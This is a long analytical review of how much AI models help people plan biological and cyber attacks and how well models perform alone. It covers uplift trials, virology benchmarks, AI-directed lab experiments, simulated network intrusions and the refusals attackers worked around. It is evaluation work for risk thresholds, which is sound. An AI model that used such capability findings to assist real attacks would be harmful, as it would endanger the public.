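Trials with novices can't show when experts using AI cross a threshold, and experts may well cross it first. Since 2024, researchers have run several controlled trials in which people with biological training worked with or without AI. In all of them, participants produced written work, such as a plan or a prediction, and did not have to make a plan work in a laboratory.

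OpenAI, RAND and the biologist Kevin Esvelt ran the earliest trials, and most of the later evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a planning trial with PhD-level biologists. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a repeat of that trial and a second trial on more creative work. Anthropic ran the planning trial again for Claude Mythos Preview. In the table, U is the uplift ratio and a dash marks a missing detail.

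| Trial and model | Participants | Task | Control | Safeguards | Result with AI | Interval or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 with doctorates, 50 students | Written threat design | Internet | Reduced | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 (doctorates) and 0.25 (students) | Not significant |
| RAND, two models (2024) | 36 experts, students and novices | Attack plan | Internet | In place | Slightly lower with one model, slightly higher with the other | Not significant |
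| Esvelt (2025) | Biologists with graduate training | Predicting the effects of an unfamiliar hazard | No AI | – | Slightly worse | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | PhD-level biologists | Virology plan | Internet | – | Score 0.403, U = 1.32 | – |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 (2025) | PhD-level biologists | Virology plan | Internet | – | Score 0.498, U = 1.82 | – |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 (2025) | 10 with the model, 11 without | Virology plan | Internet | Removed | Score 0.668, U = 1.97 | – |
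| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10 with the model, 6 without | Virology plan | Internet | Removed | Score 0.52, 6.6 critical failures | Significantly fewer failures |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (2026) | 20 molecular biologists with PhDs | Report on novel biological work | Internet | Removed | U of about 2 | – |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | 12 with the model, 6 without | Virology plan | Internet | Removed | 4.3 critical failures | Significantly better plans |

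Anthropic's written results include no confidence intervals, and its groups were small. A trial with 10 people in one group and 11 in the other has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more, which is over twice what researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

### The first trials

OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. People with doctorates improved more than students on both accuracy and completeness. For completeness, their scores rose by 0.82 points, compared with 0.41 for students. The gains on both measures could have been due to chance.

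RAND's participants used publicly available models, whose refusals hindered them. The null result therefore applies to those models with their safeguards in place, and an attacker using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

Esvelt asked biologists to predict the consequences of a hazard they didn't know. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the model's false claims misled them. A specialist in the subject might have caught the errors, but these participants' general training in biology wasn't enough.

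### Anthropic's planning trial

Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic named two results that would be an important signal of growing capability: an uplift ratio above 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, among biologists using the model.

The assisted group scored 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score. This implies that the control group scored about 0.339, so the assisted group needed just over 0.678 to double it and fell short by about 0.01.

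Three months later, the Opus 4.6 card restated the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 and the average number of critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio falls to 1.8. The restatement changed the score by several times its original distance from the mark, so the second decimal place of these ratios means little.

Anthropic also changed the time limit between trials, from two days for Opus 4 to four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Biologists using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5, and Anthropic says the different conditions may explain some of the differences. Comparisons within a trial are therefore more reliable than the trend from one model to the next.

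A May 2026 review of uplift research lists 33 participants in the Mythos Preview trial, but this total includes ten people who used Opus 4.6 and five runs of Mythos Preview acting alone. Only 18 people took part in the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet.

The review also gives average scores of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, which makes U about 1.7. Anthropic reports critical failures in its text but shows these scores only in a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, gives the control group's score as 0.27, which would make U about 2.4. The threshold Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5 lies between these two readings.

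Nobody in the planning trial wrote a complete plan. In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists spent up to 16 hours devising catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview. Graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and the review says they judged none fully viable. Anthropic describes no control group, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift.

### Counting critical failures

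In February 2026, Anthropic lowered its threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to meet. Two months later, the company reported that biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. They would have been the first group to meet the old threshold, but they were far from meeting the new one.

Anthropic argued that the new mark better represents the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex plan into physical work. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently and with the same probability. With an average of 4.5 failures, each one occurs a quarter of the time, and the chance that a plan has none is

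0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.6%.

With an average of 1.8, the chance is

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%.

Any one failure ruins the procedure, so a group that only just met the old mark would produce almost no workable plans. But failures probably cluster in practice, because someone who misunderstands one step will often misunderstand related ones. Clustering would leave more plans with no failures, even with the same average number of failures per plan.

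But Anthropic had presented the old mark of 4.5 as a signal of rising capability, and an early warning has to come before people can succeed. It could have kept that mark as a sign to prepare and added 1.8 as a sign that the danger was close.

The average also doesn't show how good the best plans were. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best plan written with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems to have helped the typical biologist more than the strongest one. However, with ten or twelve plans in a group, the best result depends heavily on luck.

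The overall scores come from a 96-point rubric that gives credit for partly correct plans, so a plan can earn many points for its sound parts and still be useless. Scores and counts of critical failures can therefore give different results. Biologists with Opus 4.6 scored barely higher than those with Opus 4 (0.52 and 0.50), but averaged 6.6 critical failures compared with 8.4.

A rubric can also penalise brevity. When Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on an automated virology task, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that often skipped small steps the rubric rewarded. An experienced biologist could likewise lose marks by leaving out steps that any colleague would know.

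### Experts' and novices' gains

The next table compares Anthropic's biologists with the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study. The biologists' scores without AI are their assisted scores divided by the published ratios. The last column gives the points gained with AI as a share of the points missed without it.

| Group and task | Without AI | With AI | Points gained | U | Share of missing points gained |
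|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, virology questions | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Novices, pathogen questions | 10.4 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 4.0 | 34% |
| Biologists, plan with Sonnet 3.7 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Biologists, plan with Opus 4 | 27.4 | 49.8 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Biologists, plan with Opus 4.5 | 33.9 | 66.8 | 32.9 | 2.0 | 50% |

Novices answering virology questions and biologists planning with Opus 4 gained almost the same number of points, but the novices' uplift ratio was three times as high. Biologists with Opus 4.5 gained the most points in the table, yet every novice ratio was at least twice theirs. A developer would therefore worry most about novices if it ranked these results by ratio, but about biologists with Opus 4.5 if it ranked them by points.

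Part of the disagreement comes from the highest possible ratio of assisted to unassisted scores, which is 2.95 for biologists who score 33.9 without AI and almost 20 for novices who score 5.1. This limit also depends on the conditions of the trial. The Opus 4.5 control group had four days and scored higher than the Opus 4 control group, which had two, so the assisted score needed to double the control group's score rose from about 55 to 68.

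The biologists received partial credit, but the novices answering virology questions did not. All-or-nothing scoring pushes the unaided novices' scores towards zero, which raises the ratio of their aided to unaided scores and widens the gap between the two groups' ratios. The tasks and models also differed, so the table shows that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking, but not which group AI helps more.

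OpenAI's trial allows a fairer comparison because it reports separate gains for experts and students on the same tasks. The experts, who had doctorates, gained 0.88 points in accuracy, about three and a half times the students' 0.25. The uplift ratio is 1 plus the gain divided by the unaided score, so students would have the higher ratio only if their unaided accuracy was less than 28% of the experts'. For example, if experts averaged 6 out of 10 without AI, students would have had to average less than 1.7. Experts therefore probably improved more in accuracy on both measures, but the gains were too uncertain to confirm this.

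For a threshold based on successful attacks, the number of extra successes per hundred attempts would matter more than either measure, and rubric points don't measure this. The biologists with Opus 4.5 gained 33 points but still averaged more than five critical failures, so the model may not have helped them produce any more workable plans.

### A doctorate, a specialist and a team

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team that uses a model in place of a world-leading specialist. A biologist with a doctorate in another field is closer to the person who would need that specialist than to the specialist. OpenAI called its participants with doctorates experts, but Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes a trial with PhD chemists as a "non-expert" exercise because the chemists lacked the relevant specialty.

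In the Mythos Preview planning trial, the biologists' general training seems to have added little to the model's own work. The five plans the model wrote alone scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the plans biologists wrote with it. On this task, the biologists, who had doctorates, resembled the novices who could not improve on what the model produced alone.

Specialists may get much more out of a model. Anthropic asked over a dozen of them, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to probe Mythos Preview. Most developed a plan with it that they judged to have only narrow gaps, whereas the ten PhD-level biologists in the scenario exercise produced no plan that graders thought likely to succeed. But the specialists rated their own plans, while outside graders rated the biologists' plans, which could account for some of the difference. The specialists also said that closing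 the gaps would still take substantial outside expertise.

For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic switched from testing individuals to testing teams. In one exercise, six teams worked on a defensive problem in plant biology. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

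Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had "nullified" the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence for CB-2 capability. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places in one out of five such contests. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but six teams are too few to rule out that specialists kept a smaller advantage. No team worked without AI, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

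Graders estimated that this kind of work would take 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average estimate of 72.5. The teams took 16 hours. Counting those hours as two working days gives a speed-up of about 36 times, but only the 16 hours were measured. A control group might have worked faster than the graders estimated or submitted something simpler that was just as good.

Two other exercises with Mythos 5 had similar limits. In one, five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, wrote catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical gaps, and Anthropic describes no control group. The other exercise, with chemists, compared seven people using the model with three using only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but with only three controls, one unusual result could considerably change the size of the measured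 effect.

Anthropic thinks users need both scientific expertise and skill with language models to get the best results from Mythos 5, and says performance falls quickly when they steer it badly. A trial of biologists who work alone and are new to such models could therefore understate what a well-organised team would achieve.

Developers don't run human trials for every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports only automated tests for biological risk. Anthropic left out uplift trials and expert probing because it judged that the model did not exceed Mythos 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on a later model, urges the company to expand its evaluations involving people.

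Other developers had published less by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial by Anthropic and none by six competitors, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4.

### The missing laboratory trial

The May 2026 review found 11 trials that measured biological uplift against a control group. Two of them, the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot, took place in a laboratory, and both tested novices. The review found no laboratory trial with experts or people with some experience. Anthropic's trials for Mythos 5, published the following month, again ended in written plans, so they did not fill this gap.

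The gap matters because a higher score for a written plan could understate or overstate how much a model helps trained biologists in practice. They already have many of the manual skills that novices lack, so they might turn better advice into finished work more often than novices do. But they may also already know how to avoid the failures covered by a model's advice, and then the model would add little beyond speed.

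A trial with trained biologists would be hard to run. They are expensive to recruit, and many might finish without AI, which would leave little room for improvement. If 60% would finish without AI and 80% with it, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest assisted group in Anthropic's planning trial had 12.

Researchers could use fewer biologists if each one did several comparable tasks, some with AI and some without. They would compare each person's results with and without AI, so differences in skill between people would matter less. They would have to vary the order of the tasks, because anything a biologist learned from the model early on could improve later work without it.

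Anthropic says it has funded longer-term studies of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect biological risk from AI. These studies would need to include trained people to inform a threshold about expert teams.

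## Tests of AI alone in biology

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also test models working alone, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. The model answers questions or works through a computing task, and the developer compares its score with a reference score, sometimes that of human experts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or a model can work out why a virology experiment went wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave its questions to novices. One forecast estimates epidemic risk if AI matches expert virologists on the test.

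SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test for which 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each virologist had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

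To get a human score, SecureBio tested virologists only on questions in their stated specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test.

SecureBio also reported that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It compared o3's score with each virologist's on the questions that virologist had answered. Even so, o3 got more than half of the whole test wrong. The comparison covers only the virologists who took the test, each working alone.

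| Who answered | Score | Share of experts beaten on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own specialities | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | – |

The last four scores come from Anthropic, which treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. All four models scored at least twice that average, so Anthropic can no longer use it as a warning. A model first beat the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio had the results to show it.

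The test has also changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a version with 279 questions, 107 of which need no image, and reports an expert score of 21.1% on those 107. Scores from different versions are only roughly comparable.

All-or-nothing scoring of the multiple-choice questions makes the experts look worse than they are. Suppose each question had five statements and mistakes were independent. Somebody who judged 74% of statements correctly would then score

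0.74⁵ ≈ 22%,

while 85% would give a score of 44% and 90% a score of 59%. These match the scores of the experts, o3 and Opus 5. A model with more than twice the experts' score might therefore be right about nine statements in ten where they are right about three in four.

The answer key is another reason for the low expert score. It records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it. Testing groups of experts would be a fairer comparison, because virologists with a failed experiment usually ask their colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant for such tests in March 2025. SecureBio also found a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the key. As scores rise, mistakes in the key will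 account for more of the remaining errors.

### What the virology test leaves out

The person who wrote each VCT question had already noticed the problem and chosen the relevant details. Real users often leave such details out, as participants did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, and the test doesn't show whether a model would ask for them. It also doesn't include projects that last for weeks or any lab work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Some newer tests also don't show whether a model would ask for missing details. In *LifeSciBench*, for example, models give a single answer to each expert-written task, with no further exchange.

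SecureBio partly accepts the objection that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed questions. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the test covers the problems people are most likely to fail at without an experienced adviser. The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt the first point, because wrong advice misled many of its novices before their lack of manual skill became the obstacle.

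SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model this good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using language models at work. So AI alone can score highly on a test while the people best placed to benefit from it get no uplift.

### Sequence modelling and design

Anthropic's other automated tests for known weapons include two long virology tasks. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on them, both above the mark of 0.80. For novel weapons, the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both use two tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno has not published the data, so models can't have memorised the answers.

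In the first test, the model is given RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours. Each model had two hours of computing time and made eight attempts.

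Anthropic set two thresholds for the model's average score, one above three quarters of the human participants and one above the best participant. Opus 5 passed the first on both prediction and design. Anthropic doesn't report that it passed the second, but describes its performance as "matching top US labor-market performers". One of its eight attempts also beat the best participant at predicting the scores of the top sequences. But a user who ran the model eight times would need a laboratory to find out which design was best. The human baseline also combines people who had different tools available, since the earliest participants worked years before modern AI tools existed.

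In the second test, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy will assemble properly. Opus 5, by reasoning alone, did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model. No people have taken this test, so the result can't show whether Opus 5 could replace a specialist, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about. Anthropic calls both tests early indicators of an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

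A longer task separated the models differently. Anthropic asked them to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000, ending in 30 designs that would bind one protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. On the first attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. On the second, it delivered none and produced nothing for the last eight hours.

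Three runs is a small sample, but the two models had scored about the same on the short tests. The campaign was one of Anthropic's reasons for judging Opus 5 the less capable of the two in this domain. The failure also matters for whether thresholds should be based on AI alone or on human-AI teams, because a biologist who looked in every few hours could have told Opus 5 to stop checking and start designing, and the model might then have done far better.

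### Experiments that AI directed

None of these tests involves physical work. Since late 2025, OpenAI and its partners have published two studies in which a model chose experiments and people or robots carried them out.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 tried to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA, using harmless materials. In each of five rounds it proposed 8 to 10 variants of one step, and scientists carried them out and returned the results. It also proposed 13 variants of a second step in a single round. The best combination was 79 times as efficient as the standard procedure.

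Most of that gain came from the second step, where a simple change in handling gave a 36-fold improvement. The change to the first step, which OpenAI emphasised because its mechanism was new, gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The scientists measured each variant only once during the search, and when they retested the eight best versions of the first step, many showed smaller effects. They confirmed the final result with three repeats. OpenAI reports no comparison with scientists who had the same number of tries, so the study shows that GPT-5 could improve the procedure, but not that it did so better than a person would have.

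Red Queen Bio and a partner company also built a robot that follows instructions in plain English. For one of GPT-5's variants, the robot measured a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard procedure, close to the 2.39-fold that people measured. But it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. A researcher can already use a robot like this to find out which variant is better, but a tenfold loss matters much more for a weapons threshold, which concerns making something.

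In the second study, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, where robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. The goal was to lower the cost of making a standard test protein without growing living cells. Over six months, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost per gram from $698, the best published figure, to $422.

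Smith and colleagues found serious flaws in only two of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed in the main series. This error rate excludes invalid designs that software rejected before they reached the laboratory. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail that check. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes.

| Study | What the AI decided | What people did | Who did the physical work |
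|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, copying DNA | Which variants to try, and what to change after each round | Chose the procedure and the goal, wrote fixed prompts, answered clarifying questions, postponed variants that needed missing materials | Scientists |
| OpenAI, robot trial | How to turn written instructions into movements | Built the robot and tuned it for this procedure | A robot |
| Smith and colleagues | The contents of each mixture, what the results meant, which new ingredients to request | Set the goal and limits, wrote all the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded materials, corrected unreliable solutions, improved the DNA and cell extract | Robots, with some manual tests |
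| Anthropic, protein campaign | The whole plan and every design | Set the goal, the time limit and the budget | Nobody, because it ended with designs |

### How alone is AI alone?

Neither laboratory study tested AI alone, if that means people contribute nothing after giving the instruction. OpenAI writes that the "only human intervention" in the first study was to carry out the experiments and upload the data, but that was all of the physical work. In biology, somebody has to supply the materials, laboratory space and manual labor. A company can hire a contract or robotic laboratory to provide these, but that laboratory's staff then make the human contribution.

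Some of these contributions need much more skill than others. Almost anyone could learn to load a robot with prepared materials. But early in the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 flagged that identical mixtures were giving very different results, and staff had to work out which solutions to change and test them by hand. After that, variation between copies of a mixture was typically 17%, down from more than 40% in some early cases.

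OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology asks whether a model can work "without human intervention", and does not distinguish skilled help from routine labour. Under this wording, a model would fall short if a technician at a hired laboratory loaded the materials without knowing what they were for, even though nobody with expertise or bad intentions had helped it after the initial instruction. It would make more sense to ask whether people supply any skill or judgement that the AI lacks.

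A laboratory for hire would also make a novice with AI more capable. In the three-step model, a novice crossed the threshold by recruiting a skilled technician, and a hired laboratory could fill the same role. But the laboratory's operators can refuse work. Ginkgo's staff decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use and in what amounts, and their software blocked everything else. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier that is "not absolute", and how effective it is will depend partly on which experiments such operators agree to run.

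### How soon automation could remove the human partner

Smith and colleagues expect studies like theirs to become common soon, and autonomous laboratories to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work "just a few years out". Their last three rounds, with more than 15,000 mixtures, took two months. They also report that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of such experiments, so running more of them requires few extra people. Models have also become better at design. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence, across five targets, that proteins designed by the company's newest models bind as intended.

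Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower gains in biology, compared with mathematics and physics, to the need for laboratory work. OpenAI's summary of the Ginkgo study, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), says that practical details still "need experienced operators" and that the result covers one protein and one production system. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the process "not purely autonomous". It adds that the cause of the biggest improvement is hard to identify, because GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the previous record-holders' paper at about the same time as staff improved the DNA and cell extract.

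A result that robots find at one scale may also not hold at another, so someone has to check it. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells that the robots used for most tests, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in the wells.

The fast view is convincing for a single procedure that gives a clear number within a day or two on equipment already set up. Both studies tested this kind of procedure. A whole project involves many procedures, some with slow or ambiguous results, and Ginkgo's staff had to write the robots' instructions even for the one procedure in their study. The researchers who predict success also work for the companies that sell the automation (Ginkgo) and the models (OpenAI).

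Smith and colleagues chose not to let GPT-5 write those instructions, so their study doesn't show whether it could have. A better test of the fast view would be to give a model a procedure the laboratory had never run and count how often staff had to step in before the procedure worked.

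## Cyber attacks: tests, incidents and the people involved

In the three-step model, AI alone never crossed the threshold because it scored zero on physical work, such as loading a robot or handling a sample. Many cyber attacks require no physical work, so an AI agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) may be able to carry out every step. People may then need to provide only an instruction, computing power and sometimes access to the target's network.

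AI acting alone is easy to test in cyber attacks because an assessor can run a model in a copy of a simulated network as often as they like. Trials with people take months, so there is more evidence about what AI can do alone in this area than about what people can do with it.

### A simulated corporate network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes the first model to finish the simulation. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of the first model. The table also covers Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment. A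 dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, the newer one would lead by three or more successes in about 13% of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it improved.

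A long attack also turns small gains in reliability into large gains in success. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts would then pass each step 96.3% of the time, because

0.963³² ≈ 0.30,

and one that finishes 60% would pass each step 98.4% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% is enough to double the number of completed attacks.

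AISI made the task easier than a real attack by giving the models network access at the start, including no active defenders, and not penalizing the models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI reported no attempts by people, with or without the model, so these results give neither an uplift ratio nor a synergy ratio. An expert who checked on the work occasionally might have helped some of the failed attempts succeed, as a biologist might have helped Opus 5's protein campaign succeed.

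### Doubling times for task length

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, that changes the growth from

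2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8-fold to 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9-fold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results marked a new, faster trend, partly because the two models could already do nearly all of the test's tasks. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in the full set and relied on estimates for the rest.

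The horizon also depends on how much text a model may read and write during a task, measured in units called tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable, but up to 100 million in the simulated networks, where performance was still rising at the limit. A separate analysis, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, estimates that the horizon doubles every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. When its researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the model's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That equals about ten months of progress at the estimated rate, though some of the gain may come from having a second try.

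A developer that tests with a small budget could therefore record that a model crossed a threshold many months after it did. Attackers may also soon be able to use similar models without a developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI reported that the gap in cyber capability between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had narrowed. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

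### A randomised trial of attackers with chatbots

Few controlled trials have compared people doing offensive cyber work with and without AI. Some related studies cover defence, such as *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), in which 58 people looked for phishing emails or network intrusions and made fewer of certain errors with AI. Others are very small. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using AI with entrants in a national contest.

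AISI commissioned a much larger trial from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants, chosen at random, had access to AI models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants were novices or more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity, but none were expert attackers. They had eight hours to work on three simulated attacks.

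On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Few of these differences were statistically significant.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the two skill groups were equal in size, each comparison included about 39 people with AI and 39 without it. When success rates are near 50%, a comparison this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 30 percentage points, so it would often miss an 18-point difference.

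AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, more than it helped them at every step. Refusals slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

### The same attacks with AI alone

RAND soon had evidence that the limit was not AI's ability to carry out the attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on the same challenges. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own code, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get past processes that had stopped responding.

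That is close to AI acting alone, because the little help humans gave required no hacking expertise. However, one model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what their participants could not. This is plausible for these challenges, but they did not test any novices with the agent. They also switched from 2025 to 2026 models and from a chatbot to an agent at the same time, so their result can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of removing the person who typed in the commands.

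A 24-hour university hacking contest helps separate what human-AI teams can do from what AI can do alone. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of 95 contestants an assistant based on three Claude models. In parallel, they ran agents with the same models on the same 17 new challenges.

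The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have put it second among the human teams. Claude Code, an ordinary coding tool, would have come third with 4,600. The agents ran on models no better than those the contestants had, so most teams were getting less out of the models than an agent could.

The way contestants used the AI may explain this. They had said they would work through problems with it, but the chat logs show that they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the AI suggested a command, they typically reported the result 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. An expert who read some of the logs thought the person was often just passing text between the AI and the computer, a job that an agent does faster.

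The comparison was not randomised. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and 4,900 was the best score from 12 combinations of agent and model. The second-placed agent scored only 1,100 with the weakest model. People also solved a larger share of the reverse-engineering challenges than the agents did. These challenges involve working out what a program does without its original code.

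An AI that acts alone during a contest may also depend heavily on work people did beforehand. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes contests run by Palisade Research in which four of six AI teams, competing against about 150 human teams, solved nearly every challenge. One AI team had spent about 500 hours building its system, and another had spent 17 hours refining prompts for existing ones. Those hours don't count as human help if "acting alone" is measured from the moment the AI receives its instruction, but an attacker without a ready-made agent would have to do that work.

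### Reverse engineering, with people and then without

The most careful comparison of novices and experts comes from reverse engineering. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described novices, who averaged two years' experience, and 24 self-described experts, who averaged six. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty and could use AI for one of them, chosen at random. The models, such as GPT-4o, dated from 2024. Two researchers graded how well each person's write-up explained the program, then divided the score by the minutes taken.

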